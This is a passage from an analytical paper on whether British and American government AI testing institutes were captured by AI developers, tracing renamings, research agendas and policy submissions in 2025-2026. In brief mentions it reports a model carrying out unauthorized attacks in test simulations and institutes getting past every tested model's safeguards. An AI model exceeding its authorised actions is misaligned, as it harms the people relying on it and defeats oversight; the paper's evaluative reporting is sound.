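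One of their patterns, "government adopting industry framing," comes close to cognitive capture. If a minister tells Reuters that the country must cut red tape to win the AI race, a coder can correctly note that companies use the same words. But the coder cannot tell from the article whether the minister got them from a lobbyist, has favored deregulation since university, or is reading a speech someone else wrote. The article is even weaker evidence of what testers at an institute think, since they may disagree with the minister.

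The coding is better evidence of which arguments were circulating. Competitiveness was the argument that most often accompanied industry framing by governments, appearing with it in eight articles. The average number of patterns per Reuters article rose from about two around the first two summits to about three in early 2025, when Britain renamed its institute. Officials who began to talk about competitiveness that spring could have picked up the argument from newspapers, ministers or companies. Industry influence may have put it into circulation, but close contact between testers and developers would then have added little.

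*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studies a setting where companies had a more direct audience, a US Senate subcommittee that held six hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 witnesses came from the technology industry. Leach argues that their accounts of AI's past and future made some kinds of regulation seem impractical or even anti-American. However, a senator at a two-hour hearing has far less contact with companies than a tester who works with their engineers at each release.

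Industry dominates written comments on proposed federal policies less than one might expect. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) extracted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. They found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture, the process Wagner described in environmental rulemaking. But they counted citations, so a company that described its own unpublished tests without citing anything would appear to have supplied no evidence.

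### Safety research as a reason to wait

A company can influence an institute's outlook by promoting a form of safety work that makes laws seem premature. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that developers have used model testing this way. Companies first present their tests as rigorous enough to show when a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, which supports voluntary "if-then" commitments to add certain safeguards if a model reaches that level. They also describe the science of testing as "nascent," which becomes a reason to fund more research and put off detailed laws. The research then makes the voluntary commitments look more credible, which becomes a reason to delay laws further.

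Yew and Judge give examples from two developers. In 2023 OpenAI urged the US government to help develop the "nascent" practice of evaluating risks. In 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, writing about a California safety bill, called the newness of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." Government institutes matter to this argument because their involvement makes company testing look more scientific and independent. Yew and Judge fear that institutes could go from making AI safe to persuading the public that private arrangements are enough.

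The two claims about testing are compatible, though. A test can be good enough to show that one model can carry out a cyberattack but too crude to show that another can't. Someone who believes this can sincerely support if-then commitments and also doubt that lawmakers know enough to write detailed technical rules. Anthropic's belief that the science was young did not stop it from later telling California's governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Yew and Judge argue that even useful safety measures can hold off regulation, and they do not claim that the companies' measures are ineffective.

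An institute that describes its methods as immature is therefore probably being accurate. It would be more revealing if its staff advised ministers that immature methods were a reason to do without binding rules, especially if they couldn't say how mature the methods would have to become. Such advice is seldom public, but a government could publish it after a delay, as some central banks do with their minutes.

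### Which harms the institutes study

The institutes' choice of subjects is easier to check. The British institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, covers six areas of risk. Developers describe the risks they track in their safety frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The table compares the agenda with these frameworks as they stood in 2025.

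| Possible harm | British institute's agenda | Developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Included | Included |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included |
| AI escaping human control | Included | Included in some form |
| Manipulation of people | Included | OpenAI removed persuasion in April; Google DeepMind added manipulation in September |
| Fraud and other ordinary crime | Included | Left mainly to rules for users |
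| Disruption as AI spreads through society | Included | Mostly absent |
| Discrimination | Not a listed area | Absent |
| Lost jobs and lower pay | Not a listed area | Absent |
| Market power of AI companies | Not a listed area | Absent |

The overlap is greatest for the most catastrophic risks, and it extends to methods. The institute and the developers both give models automated tasks of increasing difficulty and have experts try to draw out their most dangerous abilities. The institute also plans to compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet, an approach OpenAI had already used for biological risks. This is a reasonable way to decide whether a model increases the danger, but it is also convenient for developers, because it disregards any help from the model that someone could have found elsewhere with more effort.

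The two sides differ more on thresholds. A developer's framework is supposed to state the level of ability at which the company must add safeguards. The institute's agenda sets no such level and doesn't specify when a company should hold a model back. Instead, the institute has helped companies with their own frameworks. It organized a conference on them in 2024, and in February 2025 it published papers on how developers could put them into practice, according to AISI's list of publications. Yew and Judge worry about this kind of arrangement, in which public experts improve a system whose limits the companies set. The institute's help may also have made the companies' promises more specific and so easier to enforce later.

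The order of events does not show that the institute simply copied the companies. Anthropic published its policy first, in September 2023, about six weeks before Britain announced the institute. But the British government already had a taskforce working on frontier AI, and before the Bletchley Park summit it asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. OpenAI's framework appeared in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. Governments did much to turn Anthropic's policy into a standard practice.

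### Who left out the other harms

The missing subjects would be evidence of a shared outlook if the institute's staff had chosen to leave them out. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document of November 2023, named "societal harms" alongside misuse. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so the absence of discrimination from the agenda published three months later looks like a minister's decision. The agenda attributes changes in the program to new AI capabilities and risks and to "government and international priorities," but doesn't specify the cause of each change. Staff may have welcomed or even suggested the instruction, but the public documents don't show this.

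Ministers do not seem to have ruled out work on jobs or market power in the same way. Here the agenda's criteria offer an explanation, since they favor risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models make worse, and that a government research body is well placed to reduce. Britain also has an equality regulator and a competition authority, which began examining the market for large AI models in 2023, so the institute could sensibly leave those subjects to others. The criteria would be more suspicious if the institute applied them only to subjects that might embarrass developers.

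The institute has studied some effects of AI on work. In February 2026 it published a pilot study, run alongside the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI models raise workers' productivity on common tasks. A developer would welcome this question, since a large gain helps to sell its products. It would be less happy with a study of whether employers then cut jobs or wages. But one pilot is too little to show that the institute prefers convenient questions, and the subject also suited a government that hoped AI would bring economic growth.

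Other work goes beyond developers' frameworks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a team that studies AI's effects in settings such as finance and critical infrastructure, and it has warned that AI tools are undermining learning in schools. It has also published research on whether chatbots misinform voters. However, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes the institute's tests as covering areas "critical to national security and public safety." That description matches the ministers' emphasis on security at least as well as it does the companies' frameworks.

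Politicians' influence is even clearer in the American case. In addition to Lutnick's instructions, President Trump used his AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its main guide to AI risks. The American institute's work before 2025 would be better evidence of its staff's beliefs, because the Biden administration wanted it to take a broad view of safety and was concerned about discrimination. If the staff neglected discrimination even then, politicians' orders would not explain the gap.

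### What the institute's criticism of developers shows

The British institute often publishes findings that developers would probably rather not see in the news. In April 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reported mixed findings on Anthropic's models. In May, The New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. In September, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. In October, it published criticism of an Anthropic model's conduct during one of the institute's own tests. Unlike the institute's first results in 2024, these reports named the models.

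A thoroughly captured institute would have little reason to publish these reports. They are strong evidence against the simplest version of cognitive capture, in which officials come to feel they should protect a company's reputation, but weaker evidence against a subtler version, in which officials share a developer's view of what counts as a problem. A company's safety team also looks for models that cheat, attack other systems or give dangerous advice, and it can use an institute's findings to improve the next model. An institute could therefore criticize every model it tested without ever questioning whether companies should be building more powerful ones so quickly.

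In the institute's list of publications up to late October 2026, no title or summary recommends that a company delay or withdraw a model. This fits the subtler version of capture, but it also fits the institute's legal position. The institute is not a regulator, and ministers may expect to receive any such advice privately. An evaluator who wanted a release stopped might not be allowed to say so publicly.

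The institute's language is similarly ambiguous. Its agenda lists being an "independent technical partner to labs" as one of its three main routes to impact, and it has announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Officials might call developers partners because they have come to identify with them, or because they need access to their models despite privately distrusting them. "Partner" is also an ordinary word in government, and the institute uses it for the police and the intelligence services.

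A proposal that would burden developers would be more informative than criticism or friendly language. In October 2026 the institute published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need, which it intends to develop with industry and others. Outsiders could compare each recommendation with what the leading companies already did. If nearly all the recommendations described existing practice, the institute would be basing its standards on what the industry was already willing to do. If several required expensive changes that companies had resisted, it would be hard to argue that the staff saw the problem just as the companies did. The comparison would be fairest if it used what companies did before the institute consulted them, since they might adopt a practice early once they knew it was coming.

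### A shared research community

An institute and a developer could both have taken their outlook from the researchers who were studying dangerous AI before governments set up the institutes, so even a close match would not show that one got it from the other. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May 2023 by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and 20 co-authors, proposed testing models for abilities such as hacking and manipulation. The co-authors included Jade Leung, who later joined the British institute, Paul Christiano, who later joined the American one, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the academic Yoshua Bengio. The paper appeared before Anthropic's policy and before either institute existed. When the institutes later tested for much the same abilities as the companies, some of the people who had proposed the tests were working at the institutes and others at the companies.

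On this account, institutes and companies could come to share views without anyone persuading anyone. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on private markets for AI regulation, points out that the people qualified to work in an industry often also have the skills and contacts to regulate it, which can lead to "group-think about what the risks are." Fellowships that send people to both institutes and developers would have a similar effect. The shared view might also be right, and people might hold it because their common education taught them something true.

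Some of the institutes' priorities have support outside the companies. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities for AI safety, had academics from Berkeley and Tsinghua University on its planning committee. It includes tests for dangerous abilities and for loss of control, as the British agenda does, but also research on how AI affects society after its release. The comparison is imperfect because researchers from developers also took part, and the institutes had already been publishing their own priorities for more than a year.

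A research community clearly separate from the companies is hard to find. Academic capture came up in ten of the 17 interviews in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, since companies fund university research and control the computing power that much of it needs. One interviewee recalled asking a small group at an academic conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had. Companies may therefore have helped form the outlook that the institutes later absorbed from researchers. By Carpenter and Moss's definition, this could count as capture only if the companies had funded the research to weaken regulation.

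The best way to separate the two accounts is to look at cases where researchers and companies disagree. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its framework and said it would handle it through other policies. The British institute did not follow OpenAI on this subject. It kept "human influence" in the agenda it published the next month, and that December the journal *Science* published the institute's large study of how AI models persuade people. This is only one case, and the study was probably under way before OpenAI changed its framework, but researchers could collect others. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause could be another, if the institute has ever advised ministers on whether developers should make such commitments.

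Views on binding law offer another test of where the institutes' outlook comes from. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues, again including Leung, argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that industry self-regulation would not be enough, and discussed licensing the most capable models. This part of the research community, which included some developers' employees, was therefore willing to support rules that many companies later opposed. If people with such views joined an institute and still held them years later, the research community would be the more likely source of their outlook. If they came to prefer voluntary commitments, the companies might have changed their minds, but so might ministers or new evidence. Leung's public role makes her a poor subject for this test, since a government adviser can't freely contradict the government. Confidential interviews with former staff would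 be more useful.

A survey could compare the views of institute testers, company safety staff and independent researchers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of an institute's testers rank loss of control among the three most serious risks from AI. If 75% of AI safety researchers who have never worked for or taken money from a developer agree, the testers probably share the view of their field. If only 35% of those researchers agree, but 85% of company safety staff do, the companies become a more likely source of the testers' view. The survey should also ask about matters outside the researchers' technical expertise, such as whether an outside body should be able to stop a release. Its weakest point would be the comparison group, since researchers who avoided company money may have done so because they already distrusted the companies.

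## Did capture make the turn toward competitiveness easier? The US and UK cases

If an institute's staff share the developers' outlook, a minister who wants to narrow its work should meet little resistance. Britain narrowed its institute's mission in February 2025 and the United States did the same in June, and no staff are known to have protested in public. They may have stayed quiet because they shared the developers' outlook, or they may have disagreed but had no say in the decision.

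### What each explanation predicts

Four explanations for the changes lead to different expectations:

- Economic capture: the changes should match what developers had asked for and should benefit them. Changes that ignored their requests would count against it.
- Cognitive capture: staff should accept the new aims as natural, and few should object. Ideally there would be signs that staff were moving that way before anyone ordered them to.
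- Political control: the changes should follow the wishes of elected leaders, even when developers want something else.
- Security events: the changes should follow new threats and deal with them, as when a government expands cybersecurity testing because a new model is unusually good at hacking.

Many events fit several of these explanations at once. When leaders and developers want the same thing, economic capture and political control predict the same change. A new threat usually has to change a leader's priorities before it can change an agency's, so security events and political control overlap too. Silence from staff is weak evidence of cognitive capture, because civil servants can rarely contradict a minister in public and may fear for their jobs. The most informative events are those in which political leaders did something different from what developers asked for.

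Political control also leaves open whether developers had persuaded the leaders, which they could have done without any captured testers.

### Britain in February 2025

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, days after an international AI summit in Paris. The institute would study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes such as fraud, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new criminal misuse team would work with the interior ministry, and the institute would assess risks with the defense ministry's science laboratory.

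Kyle played down the shift, promising in the press release that the institute's work "won't change" and telling Parliament ten days later that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had (Kyle, 2025). But Meyer (2025) pointed out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that Rishi Sunak's government had told the institute to study AI's effects on society, and that the institute had invited grant applications on the subject.

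Meyer also thought, mistakenly, that the institute no longer seemed concerned about AI escaping human control. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. The clearest loss was the work on bias. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias through other programs, such as a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, told Meyer it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms the institute was dropping. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported similar worries.

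New threats explain part of this. Kyle cited a rise over 18 months in the AI abilities most relevant to national security. In 2024 models had performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time, and the institute had got past the safeguards of every model it tested. Reports of AI-generated images of child sexual abuse had quadrupled in a year. These are good reasons to add a criminal misuse team, but they would justify dropping work on bias only if the institute was short of people, which Kyle did not claim. He argued instead that scientists are not politicians and should not decide what counts as discrimination.

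That is a political argument, and it came just after Britain and the United States had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. JD Vance, the American vice president, had told the summit he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Meyer concluded that Britain was aligning itself with President Trump. The British government also had its own reasons, since in January it had published a plan to make Britain one of the world's largest centers of AI innovation. Whether Kyle mainly wanted to please Washington or to attract investment, political control explains the end of the bias work better than new threats do.

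There is less evidence of economic capture. No developer is known to have asked the British government to stop its institute from studying bias. Anthropic did benefit from an agreement announced the same day, under which the government would explore using Claude in public services. But the Sovereign AI unit, a separate part of government, had negotiated it. The agreement was not exclusive, and the government said it wanted similar ones with other companies. The institute did not treat Anthropic gently afterwards, and in 2026 it repeatedly published unflattering findings about the company's models.

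The agreement still created a conflict of interest for the minister, who oversaw the testers while seeking business partnerships with the companies they tested. Kyle said in Munich that the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier companies, and that its testing was "not a barrier to market access." Adair Turner had worried about a similar pressure at Britain's financial regulator. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) noted that the safety institute's new defense partnership followed announcements that major AI companies would adapt their models for national security. A tester with a security mission could help those companies win national security customers, but the timing alone doesn't show that any company sought the change.

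Little is known about what the staff thought. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in the press release that its focus had been on security from the start, though he was unlikely to say otherwise there. If he was right, the staff were already concentrating on much the same dangers as the developers before Kyle told them to, as we would expect under cognitive capture. But Sunak's government had founded the institute mainly to study extreme risks, so the staff may have been following their first instructions. They also kept more of the original mission than the press release implied, including work on manipulation.

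### What American developers had asked for

American developers' requests are much better documented. In October 2024, two weeks before the presidential election, a technology trade association and an advocacy group organized a letter urging Congress to establish the American institute in law (ITI and ARI, 2024). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, as did campaigners for AI safety such as Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The signers based their case on American innovation, leadership and national security. Both companies and safety campaigners were therefore using the language of competitiveness before Trump won the election, although the campaigners may have chosen it because they thought it would persuade Congress.

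Legislation would also have made the institute harder to redirect, so it is odd that developers wanted it if they hoped for a friendlier mission. They may have wanted a stable federal partner that could make state laws seem unnecessary. Each chamber had a bill, but Congress enacted neither.

In early 2025 the new administration invited proposals for its AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) explicitly named the institute and asked the administration to "preserve" it, build on its agreements with companies, and have NIST develop national security tests for powerful models. It also said developers should have to test their models if evidence showed that AI posed critical national security risks. TechTarget reported that a think tank asked the administration to preserve the institute but refocus it on standards.

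OpenAI went further. In its submission of March 13, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, suggested "reimagining" the institute. On June 3, less than 12 weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its transformation into CAISI. Several of OpenAI's requests have close counterparts in the announcement:

| OpenAI's requests, March 2025 | Commerce Department's announcement, June 2025 |
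|---|---|
| A single "front door" to the federal government for AI companies | "Industry's primary point of contact" in the government |
| Purely voluntary cooperation | Voluntary agreements |
| Checks of foreign models for back doors and malign influence | Evaluations of adversaries' models for back doors and malign foreign influence |
| Technical standards for national security risks | Guidelines on security, and help for industry in writing voluntary standards |
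| Diplomacy on behalf of American companies in standards bodies and with foreign regulators | Work to prevent burdensome foreign regulation and ensure "U.S. dominance" of AI standards |
| Classified intelligence on threats for companies | No mention |
| Easier routes to government contracts | No mention |
| Protection from state laws on frontier models | No mention |

The wording is also similar. In an interview on the day of the submission, Lehane said the institute could be the main point of contact between the federal government and the private sector, according to Insurance Journal. If economic capture played a part in either country's change of mission, the evidence for it is clearest here.

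But the administration could have influenced OpenAI instead. Lehane opened the submission by quoting Trump's executive order of January 2025, which made American dominance in AI official policy, and then quoted Vance's speech in Paris. OpenAI already knew what the administration wanted, so its proposals would have resembled the administration's decisions even if no official had learned anything from them. A Commerce Department draft from before March 13 would help show who influenced whom, but none is public.

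Developers also did not get everything they wanted. OpenAI did not get protection from state laws, which Lehane acknowledged would take an act of Congress, and Anthropic did not get the conditional testing requirement it had sought. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been presented as national security and promised that they would no longer limit innovators. Neither company had raised this theme in connection with the institute. The institute never had the power to regulate anyone, so the complaint looks more like a message to the president's supporters than a reply to developers.

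Observers disagreed about how much had changed. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which MacKenzie wrote for the advocacy group that had helped organize the 2024 letter, described the institute's core mission as continuing under a new name. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) described a move from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Both were partly right, because the stated mission changed a good deal but the daily work of testing models changed less. Almost a year later, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the center had been expected to turn from safety to acceleration but had kept testing.

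Working closely with developers became an official duty of the center in July 2025. Trump directed it, through the AI Action Plan, to work with leading American developers to protect the private sector from security risks, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's own submission, though the company still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards. A company has reasons to make such a claim whether or not it is true, since it flatters the government and makes the company look influential.

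The American evidence from 2025 is of almost no use for judging cognitive capture. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left four months before the renaming, and there is almost no public record of what the remaining staff thought of it.

### Evaluations of Chinese models

The center soon began publishing critical reports on Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported "shortcomings and risks" in models from DeepSeek, and in May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, praised this work for helping American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

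All four explanations predict these reports. OpenAI had asked for them, Trump had ordered them, and DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 had been a surprise. Staff may well have thought the work natural too, and there was good reason to do it, whoever benefited. In Anthropic's tests, R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person's purpose was obviously malicious.

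In Munich, Kyle also told the British institute to test models from any country, but said the results would go to allies, not the public. Both countries faced the same risks, so new threats explain the testing somewhat better than they explain the American decision to publish. Publishing the results warned possible customers. This helped the public if the warnings were sound, and helped American developers either way.

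By 2026 those customers were worth competing for. According to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*, Chinese models had accounted for more than 30% of weekly use since February on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers choose among models, up from an average of 11% a year earlier. A million tokens (small chunks of text) cost as little as 18 cents with a Chinese model and about $4 with a comparable American one. Many businesses evidently switched despite the center's warnings.

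The government had also not turned the warnings into a trade barrier by July 2026. The Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI companies to a list that would have required Americans to get a license to use their software. Officials who feared that this would stifle innovation won the argument, but the debate reopened after a powerful new Chinese model appeared. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, argued that restrictions would mainly serve a "duopoly" of OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wanted the rest of Silicon Valley to resist them. A competitiveness policy can therefore divide the industry, because protection that might help frontier developers would hurt companies that build on cheap Chinese models.

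### The American center in 2026

The events of 2026 are more revealing because the government and the developers no longer wanted the same things. But much of what is known about those events comes from anonymous sources.

In April, the Commerce Department dropped Collin Burns and chose Chris Fall to direct the center instead. A spokesman confirmed only Fall's selection on the record, while an unnamed official told Mitchell that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Mitchell's sources said Burns was still completing the hiring process, but Axios reported that he had spent four days in the job. The reason he was dropped is the least certain part of the account. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns had to go after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic.

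That motive is plausible because Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. A general White House rule against ties to developers is a less plausible explanation, since Paul Christiano stayed on as an adviser despite ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. An adviser does attract less attention than a director, however. If the Post's account is right, the episode is hard to reconcile with capture by Anthropic and fits political control very well. Still, the department's first choice shows how much the center depends on people from the companies.

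The department confirmed Fall's resignation in July without giving a reason, according to Axios' *Scoop*. An unnamed official said the appointment had always been temporary, but the department's April statement had called Fall the "next Director" and did not say the job was temporary. The department expected to name a successor within weeks but had not done so by November, ABC News reported. The resignation does not favor any of the four explanations over the others, but it left the center without a permanent director to defend its interests.

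By then the center had also stopped publishing its evaluations. The halt is well established, but the order behind it is less so. In June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order on AI. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Senator Budd's letter of June 26 to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, relied on the Journal's story, so it is not independent confirmation. Budd asked them to let the center publish "to the extent possible," arguing that its research helps American companies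 compete.

Economic capture explains the halt in publication poorly. Most of the center's findings on unreleased American models were already private, so stopping all publication did little to protect American developers and deprived them of useful criticism of their Chinese competitors. Someone serving the developers would have kept publishing the reports on Chinese models and stopped the rest.

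New threats are a better explanation here than they were in 2025. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company at first limited it to selected organizations. The Miami Herald reported that this had heightened the government's interest. The June order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Security is a good reason to keep attack methods secret, but it doesn't alone justify withholding everything, because a general comparison of a Chinese model with American ones gives attackers very little.

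The Journal's sources also described a struggle inside the administration. They saw the order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials thought it gave a new group work that the center was already doing. Rivalry between departments is a form of political control that can happen without industry influence. The complaints suggest that not everyone in government found the changes natural, although officials who are losing responsibilities will object whatever they think of AI.

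### What OpenAI wanted instead

OpenAI published its own plan on June 2, the day Trump signed the order. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) noted that the two differed mainly over who should be in charge of frontier safety. OpenAI wanted the civilian center, while the White House had turned to the NSA. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called for a law that would make the center permanent, with enough money to evaluate frontier models and the freedom to hire technical staff quickly at competitive pay.

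In March 2025 OpenAI had wanted testing to be "purely voluntary." Now it proposed that the most capable models must be evaluated by the center before release, once the center was ready, and that developers must publish the findings. This counts against the view that OpenAI only wanted a respectable but powerless institute. Under the proposal, however, the center could recommend changes but not block a release. If the center missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks.

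The deadline matters because the center is so small. If, to use invented numbers, the law allowed 30 days for each evaluation, the center could finish four in that time, and developers submitted six models at once, two could go on sale before testing was finished. More funding would reduce the problem, and OpenAI did ask for it, but Congress could pass the deadline without the funding.

OpenAI may have changed its position because it sincerely wanted stronger oversight, since it said AI had begun to accelerate its own development. It may also have found a single federal system more attractive because California, New York and Illinois had developed frontier safety laws in the meantime, and it would otherwise face several systems. Either way, the administration departed from OpenAI's plan by keeping testing voluntary, giving the NSA a leading role and letting the halt in publication continue.

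### Closer to the White House

The center's latest name change is the easiest event to explain. On September 29, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the center's name now includes his preferred term, "Super Intelligence." No developer is known to have asked for the change, and no new threat made it necessary.

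The evidence for the center's move toward the White House comes from two sets of anonymous sources. In October, the news site The Information reported that three of the center's officials would work under Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters, the site's source, a White House official, blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts describe the center moving closer to the White House, but they differ on how formal the arrangement is, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. If The Information is also right about when Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center, Cairncross had a say in running it from April, two months before he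 reportedly told it to stop publishing.

OpenAI had asked for a slightly similar arrangement, in which the director would report to a cabinet member and the White House would coordinate support from other agencies. But it had wanted this along with a law and a bigger budget, and the center got neither. The overlap is too small to favor economic capture over political control as an explanation.

Developers, meanwhile, were dealing directly with the president. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in early October, a week after he met the leaders of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026) reports that the force's head, Jay Clayton, may allow industry leaders to set up their own body to write safety and security standards. Such a body could take over much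 of the center's work on standards. If developers won this concession, it came from the White House, as Stigler's theory would suggest, and had little to do with the outlook of the center's testers.

### One company or the whole industry

Claims that "the industry" has captured the government often conflate two possibilities. One developer may have gained special influence, or the government may favor AI companies in general. If one developer has special influence, official decisions should help it at its rivals' expense. If the government favors AI companies in general, its decisions should suit most developers, and a quarrel with one company should not change the overall policy.

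Anthropic had no such hold over the Trump administration. In June 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent to warn that people could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that the next night the government imposed export controls so strict that Anthropic took the models offline. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, while an administration official complained, "They screwed us."

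Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic as well as a competitor in some markets, and its warning may have been correct, so this was not necessarily a case of one company using the government against another. But the episode shows how quickly a chief executive could get a decision by calling a cabinet secretary. The technical discussions that eventually brought the models back came after the decision. Commerce Department teams led them, with the NSA and several White House offices taking part, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

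There is a stronger case that OpenAI had special influence, because so much of the June 2025 announcement resembled its proposals. But a year later it lost the argument over who should test frontier models. British ministers offered other developers agreements similar to Anthropic's. In both countries, the evidence fits a general tilt toward the industry better than capture by one company.

In the United States, the signs of that tilt include voluntary testing, the president's call for "tremendous self-policing," and a proposed review period of up to 30 days before a model's release. According to Gizmodo, an earlier draft of the June order reportedly allowed 90 days. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) lists "susceptibility to outside interests" among the reasons to distrust the administration's oversight of AI. Yet every developer had reason to worry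 about the action against Anthropic, since the government could do the same to any of them. A White House official told Axios that innovation remained the "number one priority" but that "our hands were tied." If that account is accurate, the government favors the industry until a security scare makes this too risky, whatever the staff of the government's AI center believe.

### Would a more independent institute have resisted?

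Ministers had created both institutes by executive decision. Kyle could therefore have renamed the British one in a speech, and Lutnick could have rewritten the American one's mission in a press statement, even if neither institute had ever hired from a developer and both had been sure of access to unreleased models. Staff have no vote on such changes. They can argue in private, stall, resign or talk to journalists, and more independent staff might have done more of this.

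The British and American cases are weak evidence against the claim that recruits from AI developers made the turn toward competitiveness easier. People from the developers held more of the senior technical posts at the British institute than at the American one. If such recruits made an institute easier to redirect, the British institute should have changed more. Instead, it kept its work on loss of control and manipulation, and it still publishes criticism of leading developers by name. The American center took on the job of resisting foreign regulation and later stopped publishing. The evidence is weak because the two governments asked for different things. Kyle wanted growth but did not tell the institute to promote it, so nobody knows how its staff would have reacted to orders like Lutnick's.

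A subtler version of the claim is more plausible. Staffing may have made the change easier because few of the British institute's researchers had to stop what they were doing. Most of them studied cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control, and the institute kept all three subjects when it was renamed and dropped bias. If 30 of every 100 researchers had been experts on discrimination, Kyle would have had to reassign or dismiss them, and some would probably have protested loudly. But a ban on recruits from developers would not have made the change harder, since researchers who study extreme risks at universities and nonprofits would have had just as little reason to object. The institute would have needed people from other fields, and it could have had them only if Sunak's government had wanted them there.

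Guaranteed access would have made the testers less dependent on developers. But the American center went quiet because officials reportedly told it to, and guaranteed access to models would not have given it the right to publish its results. To make the center harder to redirect, Congress would have needed to write its tasks into law, perhaps with a duty to publish. The companies and campaigners who signed the 2024 letter were asking for the tasks to be written into law. Even then, a president could have chosen a compliant director or left the post empty.

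The European AI Office gives some idea of the difference a law makes. Its main duties come from the AI Act, which only the European Parliament and the member states' governments can amend. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so a commissioner can't remove discrimination from the Office's concerns in a speech, as Kyle did for the UK institute in Munich.

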